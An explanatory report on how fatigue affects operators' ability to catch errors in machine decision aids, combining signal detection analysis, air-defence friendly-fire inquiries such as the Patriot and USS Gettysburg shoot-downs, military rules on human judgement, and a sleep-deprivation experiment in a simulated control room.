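# Tired operators, machine recommendations and the display of uncertainty

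## What the operator has to judge, and how the judgement is measured

A decision aid is a machine that proposes an answer or an action to a person, who can accept or reject it. Armed forces use such aids to classify aircraft, sort sonar contacts and direct drones, and their operators often work at night or late in a long shift. The aids make mistakes. Two kinds of experiment in human factors research, the study of people at work with machines, bear on whether a tired operator can catch those mistakes and whether it helps to show the operator how uncertain the machine is. In one, researchers keep people awake, or at a dull task for hours, and measure how their performance changes. In the other, researchers vary what people learn about a machine's chances of being right. Few experiments do both, so any answer for tired operators has to combine findings from the two.

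A *recommendation* is what the machine proposes, and the machine's *reliability* is the share of its recommendations that are correct under stated conditions. *Reliability information* is anything the operator is told about how often the machine is right overall, or how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. An *uncertainty display* is anything that shows the operator how likely a recommendation is to be wrong.

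The operator has to decide before anyone knows whether the recommendation is correct. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit. Accepting an incorrect one is a false alarm, which here means a mistake by the operator, not an alarm sounded by the machine. Researchers also call this *misuse*, and they call rejecting a correct recommendation *disuse*. The operator can also catch the machine's error by rejecting an incorrect recommendation, which is the reason for having a person there.

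### Discrimination and response bias

An operator's record of acceptances and rejections reflects both how well they tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones (*discrimination*) and how inclined they are to accept recommendations in general (*response bias*). Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI, treating the system's inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals to detect.

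The calculation needs only the hit rate (the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts) and the false alarm rate (the share of incorrect ones that the operator accepts):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the model behind the formulas, each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two sets overlap. The operator accepts every recommendation whose impression is above some cut-off. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and c is the position of the cut-off. The operator leans towards accepting when c is negative, towards rejecting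 when it is positive, and neither way when it is zero.

Suppose an aid chooses between two answers, hostile or friendly, and is right 80 times in 100. Rejecting its recommendation means choosing the other answer.

| Operator | Accepts, of 80 correct | Accepts, of 20 incorrect | Right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 8 | 82 | 1.40 | −0.45 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 75 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| C | 76 | 12 | 84 | 1.39 | −0.95 |
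| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | no discrimination | – |

Operator A has a hit rate of 0.875 and a false alarm rate of 0.40, which give a d′ of 1.15 + 0.25 = 1.40. Operator B has rates of 0.75 and 0.25, which give 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.35. The difference is well within the margin of error, since the standard error of A's d′ on a hundred recommendations is about a third of a unit. A and B therefore tell good recommendations from bad about equally well, but B needs more convincing before accepting one. As a result, B rejects three errors that A accepts, but also ten correct answers, and gets five fewer right than a person who accepts everything without looking. Operator C, the most accepting of the three, comes close to the best score that a d′ of 1.4 allows with this aid.

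This ranking depends on treating every error as equally harmful. If a wrongly rejected recommendation counts as one unit of harm and a wrongly accepted one as four, which is reasonable if acceptance means firing, A's total is 42, B's is 40 and C's is 52. B overtakes A once a wrong acceptance is more than about three and a third times as harmful as a wrong rejection. So there is no correct level of readiness to accept until someone has decided how the two errors should be weighted, whereas better discrimination is an improvement under any weighting.

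Acceptance rates over all cases reflect both how operators handle advice and how well they do the task alone, which matters for every experiment on fatigue. Suppose B never looks at the aid, judges each case alone and is right 75 times in 100. If B's errors are independent of the machine's, B's answers will match 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 incorrect ones, the same figures as in the table. A sleepless night could therefore lower d′ just by making the operator worse at reading the screen, and only a comparison with the same person working unaided would show this.

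*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by counting only cases where the person's own judgement differed from the machine's. It pools ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, endoscopists and online participants. Fatigue was not a variable, and in some of the datasets the advice came with a confidence figure. The machines were right 77% of the time. People who disagreed with a correct recommendation switched to it in 34% of cases, and people who disagreed with an incorrect one kept their own judgement in 80%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect and leaned strongly towards rejecting both.

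Consider an operator with those habits who is right 75 times in 100 when working alone and now uses the 80-in-100 aid. In 60 cases the operator and the machine are both right. The operator also keeps 12 of the 15 right answers that the machine contradicts, and accepts the machine's correct answer in about 7 of the 20 cases that the operator would have got wrong alone. The total is 79, again just below blind acceptance. In the dataset with the widest gap in accuracy, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting the machine's advice more readily would have been enough to remove the deficit. A neutral bias works best when person and machine are about equally accurate.

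Overall accuracy can hide such differences. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants reached similar accuracy with two designs of decision aid, but the design that showed a recommendation first made them more willing to accept on less evidence, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this. An experiment that reports only the percentage of right answers, or only how often people agreed with the machine, does not show which of the two quantities changed.

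High reliability makes discrimination harder to measure. If an aid is right 95 times in 100, a session of 100 recommendations contains five errors, and accepting one more or one fewer of those errors changes the false alarm rate by 20 percentage points.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, measured by questionnaire, and reliance is behaviour, seen in what a person accepts and rejects. The two often rise and fall together, but an operator may distrust a system and have no choice but to use it, or trust one because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a machine appropriately, by which they mean telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. They call misuse over-reliance and disuse under-reliance. Twenty of the 22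 experiments used novices, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about trained crews.

Trust does seem to influence the cut-off. *Effects of trust and perceived self efficacy on aided judgement* used the bias measure from signal detection theory to gauge readiness to accept a software aid's advice. Bias differed between groups whose aids differed in reliability, and it also depended on how much participants had trusted similar systems before they began. An operator who already trusts such machines will accept more of their advice, both correct and incorrect.

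### What the operator has to go on

An operator who isn't told how reliable a system is can draw on past experience with it, on *verification* (checking a recommendation against other evidence before acting on it) and on confidence in their own view. None of the experiments that follow varied fatigue, so they show how useful these resources are to people who were not deliberately tired.

Operators can learn how reliable an aid is from experience if they find out how its past recommendations turned out. In an air traffic control task, *Automated decision aids* found that people trusted an aid with 75% reliability less than one with 95%, and that it had less effect on their choices. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, gave 36 students a shape-sorting task with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own cartoon face,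 and every trial ended with feedback. The aids' reliability influenced performance when each aid had a separate block of trials. In a second experiment, which mixed aids of different reliability together, reliability had less influence, and performance depended more on whether the current suggestion was right. This difference matters because systems at sea or in air-defence posts do not meet good and bad conditions in separate blocks.

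Operators may also never get feedback. A sonar operator, for example, can finish a watch without learning what a contact was. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how people judge an adviser without feedback. Their 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which held more and how sure they were. They then heard one of four virtual advisers and answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and each sounded either sure or unsure. Half of the volunteers received feedback on each trial. Those without it were still influenced more by the more accurate advisers, although their explicit trust ratings showed only a trend in that direction.

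Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use agreement as a stand-in for feedback and give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. Simple agreement understates the difference between advisers. If the judge is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with the 80% adviser on 62% of trials and with the 60% adviser on 54%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 8. Weighting by confidence recovers some of the lost information. Both methods mislead when errors are shared. An adviser who makes the same mistakes as the judge looks better than they are, and an operator who reads the same faulty sensor as the machine will often agree with it and be wrongly reassured.

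Verification helps more, because it adds evidence about the individual case. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) had people assess a question-answering system's answers. Without background material, they agreed with 89% of the correct answers and 61% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of a little under 1 and a marked bias towards acceptance. When they had background material to check against, agreement with correct answers barely changed, at 88%, while agreement with incorrect ones fell. This shows better discrimination, since general suspicion would have lowered both figures. Verification takes time and effort, though, and the operator has to want to do it.

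An operator's confidence in their own view is useful only to the extent that it is higher when they are right. This is called *metacognitive sensitivity*, and a common measure of it, meta-d′, uses the same scale as d′. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports mean values of 0.09 for people with human guidance and 0.13 for people with AI guidance. Both are above zero, but so low that people's confidence gave almost no indication of which judgements were right.

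In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. They saw each adviser's confidence and learned the right answer after every trial. The researchers compared each final answer with the best one that a Bayesian model could reach from the same information. Participants adjusted to the quality of the adviser but gave their own judgement too much weight, even in a second experiment that explicitly described their own and the adviser's strengths. How much accuracy they lost varied with their metacognitive sensitivity. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* also found that people used advice inefficiently. With an aid of 93% reliability, their discrimination was close to that predicted by the least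 efficient of the statistical models of joint decision-making it considered. Any loss from fatigue would therefore add to an existing inefficiency in how people use advice.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is acting on a machine's wrong output (an error of commission) or missing something it failed to flag (an error of omission) because the operator relied on the machine instead of checking. The table above covers only errors of commission, since the operator has nothing to accept or reject when the machine flags nothing. To measure errors of omission, an experiment has to include events that the machine does not report and count how many people notice them.

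A related problem is *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated task too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the evidence on complacency and automation bias and traced both to attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete and the operator's manual work draws attention away from the automated one. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also occurs in experts and in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. On this account, an operator who is able to recognise a bad recommendation may still accept it because they never looked at the evidence against it. Sleepiness and monotony also affect attention, which is a reason to expect them to worsen both problems, but the 2010 paper does not establish that.

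### Three kinds of fatigue and their measures

*Fatigue* here means reduced capacity from sleep loss, time of night or long monotonous work. Pressure to sleep rises with every hour awake, and the effects of short nights add up over days and weeks. The body clock lowers alertness during the night and early morning, even in someone who has slept. Monotonous work reduces attention within a single session, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

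The causes also aggravate one another, because a sleepy person's performance drops faster during a task than a rested person's. Experiments seldom separate them completely. For example, a volunteer who gets up at 8 a.m. and is tested after 20 hours awake takes the test at 4 a.m., so both the long time awake and the night-time low affect the result.

The standard objective measure of fatigue is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which people react to a signal that appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, usually for ten minutes. Researchers count lapses, commonly defined as reactions slower than half a second. After 12 hours awake, a volunteer may respond in 200 to 250 milliseconds almost every time. After 36 hours there are some long delays, and after 60 hours there are many, with normal reactions still scattered among them. Reactions can also slow during a long task without any loss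 of sleep. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) cites a simple reaction task in which slow responses rose from 1% to over 5% by the end. Because lapses are mixed with normal reactions, a tired operator may handle most recommendations well and fail on one, at a moment that no one can predict.

People rate how sleepy they feel on scales such as the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). These ratings are quick and inexpensive to collect. However, they are only weakly related to how impaired a person is, and over a run of short nights they rise less than impairment does, so an operator's word that they are fit to continue is poor evidence.

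The remaining method is to estimate fatigue from sleep history. A wrist monitor records movement, software infers from it when the wearer slept, and a mathematical model combines sleep pressure with the time of day to forecast alertness or the number of lapses. This suits ships and bases, where nobody can stop for a ten-minute test every two hours. However, the model forecasts the alertness of a person with that sleep history and does not measure the individual at the console. None of these methods measures discrimination, which is the operator's ability to tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one. Slow reactions show that attention is failing, but an experiment has to test discrimination directly.

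### Checking less or checking more

Theories of fatigue support two opposite expectations about what tired operators do. The first is that they save effort. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* traces this idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who observed that performance under fatigue may decline because people no longer want to exert themselves, regardless of what they can still do. Verification is optional effort, so it should be among the first things tired operators drop, and discrimination then falls. The effect on response bias is less clear. The usual assumption is that a tired person accepts recommendations without checking them, but sticking to one's first impression and ignoring the machine takes just as little effort.

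The second expectation is that tired operators compensate. The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, which Borghetti and colleagues set out in detail, has two levels of control. The lower level handles well-learned work with little effort. An "effort monitor" compares performance with the person's goals, and when performance falls short, control can pass to the upper level. The person can then either put in more effort to protect the goal, which brings strain and discomfort, or lower the goal and accept worse performance. An operator who knows they are tired and puts in more effort might check more often than usual.

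Hockey's model therefore allows both outcomes, depending on how much the goal matters to the person. A review of research on soldiers under stress, *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, draws on the same model to add that the main task may hold up while peripheral tasks, mood or teamwork suffer, or while people drift towards simpler strategies. Whether checking the machine suffers then depends on whether the operator regards it as part of the main task or as a side duty. The model also leaves open when the switch happens. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* treats how the effort monitor works as an unsolved problem and looks for signs of it in brain activity.

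The two expectations predict different results. Effort-saving should produce fewer checks, quicker decisions and a lower d′. Successful compensation should produce at least as many checks, a steady d′, and signs of extra effort such as longer decision times, reported strain or neglected side tasks. In an intermediate case, tired people check more but discriminate worse because they misread what they find. To distinguish this case from effort-saving, the experimenter has to record checks as well as acceptance rates.

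## Air-defence shoot-downs and the military rules on human judgement

Air-defence crews have long had to accept or reject machine classifications within minutes, and official inquiries into their worst mistakes show what the crews saw and could have checked. However, nobody experimentally varied the crews' fatigue or what their screens showed, and investigators examined only engagements that had gone wrong. Without counts of the correct classifications that the same crews accepted and the false ones they rejected, researchers cannot calculate the crews' discrimination or response bias.

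### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

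The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards base. Patriot's computer classifies a track by comparing its flight profile and other features with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them, so the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery interrogated the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The system did not reply, and the crew fired.

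The Ministry of Defence account does not mention any on-screen indication of how closely the track fitted the criteria, or of how often a friendly aircraft might also fit them. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Nothing in the account suggests that the crew could see that the classification was provisional.

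The crew had few means of checking Patriot's identification of the Tornado as a missile. Patriot already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features that identified a missile, so interrogating the aircraft added no independent evidence. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send and receive the encrypted IFF mode, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

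Training had also made the crew readier to accept what they saw. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats, but the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. In signal detection terms, such training moves the cut-off towards acceptance without improving discrimination. This is defensible when missiles are common and hesitation is fatal, but it produces misuse when most of the traffic is friendly.

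The two governments emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Board's findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and also named the wide criteria and the rules of engagement. The difference matters for design because a more reliable IFF would have saved this Tornado, but the next aircraft whose IFF failed would still have met the criteria.

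The Ministry of Defence did not mention fatigue in its account, or report how long the crew had slept or been on duty. The time of the engagement alone does not show that they were tired.

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. Not every sortie passed a Patriot radar, but with more than 4,000 sorties for each missile attack, even a very low rate of false classification can produce more false missiles than real ones. The panel criticised operating the system largely automatically, with crews meant to trust the software, and recommended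 more operator involvement. It also cited poor IFF performance and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It did not identify fatigue as a shortfall.

### USS Vincennes

The Vincennes case is often contrasted with Patriot because the machine's data were right and the crew acted against them. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which used recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, the network of radar, computers and displays that controls its weapons.

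The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed throughout its flight and transmitted a civilian IFF code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team thought that this operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to that range. The crew tried to verify what the aircraft was. They sent radio warnings, which went unanswered, and looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the aircraft as a possible threat.

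The term "disuse" fits this case only loosely, because Aegis did not recommend that the crew treat the aircraft as an airliner. It supplied an accurate altitude, but the crew had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. An arrow showing climb or descent would have addressed the crew's mistake. A confidence value would have been of little use, since the altitude data were accurate.

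Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack. He did not list fatigue as a cause.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed just behind its target. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later with heavy redactions, and much of what is publicly known about the night comes from journalists who read it.

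The carrier's aircraft had just struck the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, for the first time, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. The cruiser coordinated air defence for the carrier group. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reported that its equipment was in poor order. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks. It was down for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shooting. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly.

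TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of IFF faults. The system sometimes showed out-of-date returns, omitted one type of reply, or failed to match its replies to the tracks the ship received over another sensor network. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Navy officials later found that the IFF problem extended beyond this cruiser, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

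The operators on duty did not know about the IFF malfunction. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators saw them as unknown contacts. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Whereas the Patriot computer had labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the equipment on the Gettysburg failed to mark friendly aircraft as friendly, and the crew concluded that they were cruise missiles. That is closer to an error of omission than to accepting a false recommendation.

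The less reliable the IFF system is, the less a missing reply indicates that a contact is hostile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten contacts on the route back to the carrier are friendly and the rest are hostile missiles, which never reply. If friendly aircraft fail to reply one time in 100, then every 1,000 contacts will include 100 silent missiles and 9 silent friendly aircraft, and a silent contact is hostile with a probability of about 92%. If the equipment loses half of the friendly replies, there will be 450 silent friendly aircraft, and the probability falls to about 18%. The operator sees the same blank in both cases and can tell them apart only with information about the IFF's reliability or some independent evidence.

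The Gettysburg's crew had independent evidence. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the carrier group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Telling the crew about the IFF fault would have removed one false belief, but somebody would still have had to examine the remaining evidence and challenge the captain.

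Ninety-two seconds passed between the two engagements, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The cruiser was about to fire on a third jet when someone on board shouted "abort". At least one person therefore rejected a wrong identification, though too late for the first aircraft. According to Air Force Times, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship and the group had operated together on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, so they had little practice in correcting each other.

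The evidence on fatigue is mixed. WHRO calls it a factor and reports that some of the cruiser's watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. This could fit with a recent change of watch if some people stayed at their posts, but the published accounts do not identify them. The passage that Task & Purpose quotes refers only to "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the crew's understanding. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shoot-down to too little joint training, a failure to speak up and poor cohesion, and does not mention fatigue.

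Two clearer findings about fatigue from the same deployment concern other accidents. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) describes extreme sleep loss in the carrier's captain and navigator, not the cruiser's crew. Investigators said fatigue led sailors to cut corners, but they were referring to maintenance before an arresting cable failed on the carrier in May 2025. For the Gettysburg, fatigue is a reported factor, with long hours for some of the crew. No published measurement shows how tired the people who made the identification were, or whether rested people would have done better.

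### Maven and confidence values

With newer systems, the problem arises in choosing targets as well as in defending ships. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other data, picks out possible targets and presents them to military staff. US forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran.

Maven's reliability has varied greatly with conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are old and may not describe the software used in 2026, but they show why a single overall figure can mislead. An operator who had learned to expect 60% accuracy would trust the system far too much in snow.

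Object-recognition software usually calculates a score for each detection, so the system may have a confidence value that the person who approves the target does not see. It is unclear from public descriptions of Maven whether that person sees a score, or how closely such scores would match the share of detections that are correct.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Weapons under the directive must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for training in what a system can and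 cannot do.

These requirements do not oblige a display to show how likely a classification is to be wrong. Patriot's missile symbol was understandable, and a display could meet the status requirement by reporting that every component was working, even if the classification criteria were too broad. The status requirement would have been more useful on the Gettysburg, where the operators needed to know that a component had failed. The directive covers weapon systems, so it is debatable whether it applies to software that only proposes targets to a planning staff.

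More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding, but it is broader than the directive because it covers military AI in general, including decision aids. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration therefore relies heavily on training, which, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, does not prevent automation bias. It does not require systems to show a reliability figure or a confidence value on the screen.

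A group of government experts at the United Nations in Geneva has been negotiating a "rolling text" on lethal autonomous weapons. The May 2025 version concerns systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, and it calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. Its definition leaves out much of the problem considered here, because it may not cover a weapon if a person approves each engagement, however little that person can judge the recommendation.

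None of these three texts limits how long the person who approves an engagement can be awake or on duty. Such limits come from separate personnel policies. The US Navy tightened its rest standards after two destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors. John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on those standards, told WHRO that they did not apply in the same way to carrier strike groups.

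By September 2025, about three months before WHRO published Cordle's remark, the Navy had extended its crew rest policy to aircraft carrier crews, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). But GAO's recommendation that the Navy address the causes of sailors' fatigue remained open. By January 2026 the Navy had chosen an office to lead the work, and it expected to decide by September 2027 how to fund and introduce a system for managing fatigue. In *Toward a Navy Fatigue Management Program*, Cordle describes a military sleep and fatigue summit held in June 2026 and attended by more than 130 specialists, which he sees as the first real hope of change in years.

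## A simulated control room after 20 hours awake

In an experiment published in 2011 by three psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, engineering students caught more of a diagnostic aid's mistakes after a night without sleep. The aid gave no indication of how uncertain its diagnoses were, so the experiment did not test an uncertainty display. Writers on medical AI tend to assume that tired people catch fewer of a machine's mistakes. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists fatigue among the conditions that worsen automation complacency, and according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a usually reliable system, several competing tasks and the end of a shift coincide.

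### The task and the two sessions

The 32 students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When a component failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and choose a repair from a menu. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand. After a wrong choice, the alarm stayed on, and the student had to keep controlling the system until the right repair was complete.

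A decision aid displayed a diagnosis of the fault as soon as the alarm appeared. Half of the students then planned and carried out the response themselves. For the other half, the aid carried out every step once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. The software logged the clicks, so the researchers could compare the readings a student opened with those needed for a complete check. As side tasks, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

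Every student practised for four hours and passed a 45-minute test before the experiment began. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Each student then worked two sessions a week apart, from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. The night session began near the low point of the body clock, and the students had by then been awake for 20 hours, having got up at 8 a.m. the previous day. Half of the students did the day session first.

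Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults per block. Students worked alone in the first and last blocks and had the aid in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in those three blocks in each session. At the end of the fourth block of the second session, it gave a wrong diagnosis for one extra fault. By then each student had seen at least 36 correct diagnoses. Sixteen students saw the wrong diagnosis during the day and the other sixteen at night, after more than 22 hours awake.

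### More checks and fewer errors at night

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating, from 1 (alert) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Mean reaction time | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Mean of the slowest tenth of reactions | 417 ms | 446 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the needed readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

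The students may have taken longer to order a repair partly because they read more slowly, but slowness does not explain why they opened more of the readings they needed. The type of aid did not affect either measure, or how many students followed the wrong diagnosis.

The students made fewer errors at night without becoming more likely to reject correct diagnoses, so general suspicion of the aid does not explain the difference. With the aid, they identified more than 98% of faults correctly at their first attempt, with no difference between day and night. Taking 98% as the hit rate in both sessions and pooling the students in each group gives a d′ of about 2.2 by day and 3.6 at night. These values are very rough, since each student saw only one incorrect recommendation, but they point to better discrimination at night.

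The click records show that the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened an average of 75.5% of the needed readings across the aided blocks, and that they had checked less as the session went on. The nine who caught the error by day had opened an average of 94.9%. On the faulty diagnosis, the seven opened 61.5% of the needed readings and the nine opened all of them. At night, the whole group kept checking at a high level. The tired students therefore did better because they looked at the evidence against the diagnosis. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they could have sensed the error without that evidence.

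### The cost in effort and manual control

The extra care at night took more effort, by the students' own ratings, and slowed their responses to the icon. By day they had responded faster with the aid (1,907 milliseconds against 2,006 without it), but at night their responses slowed over time even in blocks with the aid. They recorded the carbon dioxide level as punctually as before. This largely fits Hockey's account of how people protect their main task.

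Performance on the main task also declined somewhat. Oxygen stayed outside its limits for longer at night, and students who received only a diagnosis took longer to identify faults at first, although they caught up in later blocks. Students whose aid also carried out the repair worked as quickly at night as by day while they had it. When they worked without it again in the last block, they took longer to find faults at night than by day. The diagnosis-only group had been awake just as long but showed no such slowdown at night, so tiredness at the end of the session is not enough to explain the difference. However, the contrast between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

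Loss of practice is a more likely cause, because a similar problem occurs in people who have slept. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by the same three psychologists (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared rested students' unaided work in the simulator before and after three blocks with an aid. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves became better at keeping oxygen within limits, while those whose aid had done the repairs became slightly worse. Both groups got faster at diagnosis, which they had all kept practising. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) state that, in general, the risk of adverse effects rises with the amount of support a system provides.

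A tired crew therefore has the most to gain from an aid that does everything, but may also be the least ready to take over if the aid stops. The Berlin students knew they would work without the aid in their last block, whereas on a real watch it might stop without notice. WSU's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* describes a laboratory study suggesting that sleep deprivation may make it harder for people to adapt to the unexpected.

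### How much weight the result can bear

The finding about checking is firmer than the finding about errors because all 32 students contributed to it in both sessions, whereas the error rates come from one wrong diagnosis per person and two groups of 16. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split eight errors between the groups at least this unevenly, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the p-value would have been about 0.11.

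The daytime error rate also varies a good deal between experiments on this simulator. In the first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 18 of 42 rested students followed a wrong diagnosis, close to the 2011 daytime rate. In the second, only 9 of 44 did so when the aid failed for the first time. At that lower rate, a group of 16 would make one error or none about 13% of the time, so the night-time result would not be unusual.

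Having seen the aid fail also makes a difference. In the second 2012 experiment, another 44 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, and only two of them followed its later one. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4% of the needed readings, against 92.0% for those who had not. The gap is almost exactly the same as the one between the night and day results in 2011. Sleep loss may therefore have made people who had never seen the aid fail as careful as experienced operators already are. If so, it would increase care less in a crew that already knows its equipment breaks.

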